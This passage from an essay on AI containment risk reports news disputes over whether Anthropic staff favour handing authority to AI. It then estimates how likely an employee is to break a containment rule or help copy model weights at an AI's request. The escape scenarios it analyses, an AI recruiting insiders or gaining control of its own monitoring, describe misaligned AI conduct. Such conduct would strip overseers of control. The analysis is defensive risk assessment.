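Lemoine changed his mind over months of conversation, but someone who already believes that AI should have more power starts closer to giving way. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. It compared their reasoning to the argument that once self-driving cars are demonstrably safer, insisting on a human driver leads to more deaths.

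An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued in public for human control, and that Anthropic trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that AI must remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. According to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he added that the argument against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI".

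Amodei also accused Axios of confusing an AI that governs society with an AI that carries out a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* notes that he did not address his earlier remarks, including one from February in which he favoured handing AI the decisions on which people's lives and safety depend. That remark fits his distinction if he meant tasks, and Mills also quotes him as saying that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they decide less well. Axios stood by its report.

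The dispute leaves the number of such employees unknown, since "some" could mean ten people or a thousand. The view isn't confined to one company. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at rival OpenAI, told Mills that people concerned with AI safety very commonly expected a handover, and that some of them welcomed it while others did not.

Believing that a handover will be right one day is very different from secretly copying a model's parameters. Someone who hopes for a safe and lawful transfer of authority may be especially strict about an unsafe one. Some people in the same workplaces also have strong doubts. Castro cites an Axios report in which more than two dozen sources said that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were asking whether some of their new models could be launched safely.

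The risk depends on how many sympathisers would act on their own. Suppose, for illustration, that 250 of a company's 5,000 employees are sympathisers. If one in 100 of them would break a containment rule when an AI asked, the chance that the company employs at least one such person is 92 percent. If one in 10,000 would, it is 2.5 percent. A company would learn more about this rate by testing employees with unjustified access requests than by asking what they think about the distant future, because their opinions would not distinguish one in 100 from one in 10,000.

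People who hold the view and have the authority to change a rule don't need to break it. If a company's leaders openly decide to give an AI control of its own monitoring, no gatekeeper has given way and nobody has anything to report. This doesn't count as release, because the operators intend the AI to have the access. An estimate based on p, N and r leaves out this case, along with the harm an AI could do through Alice.
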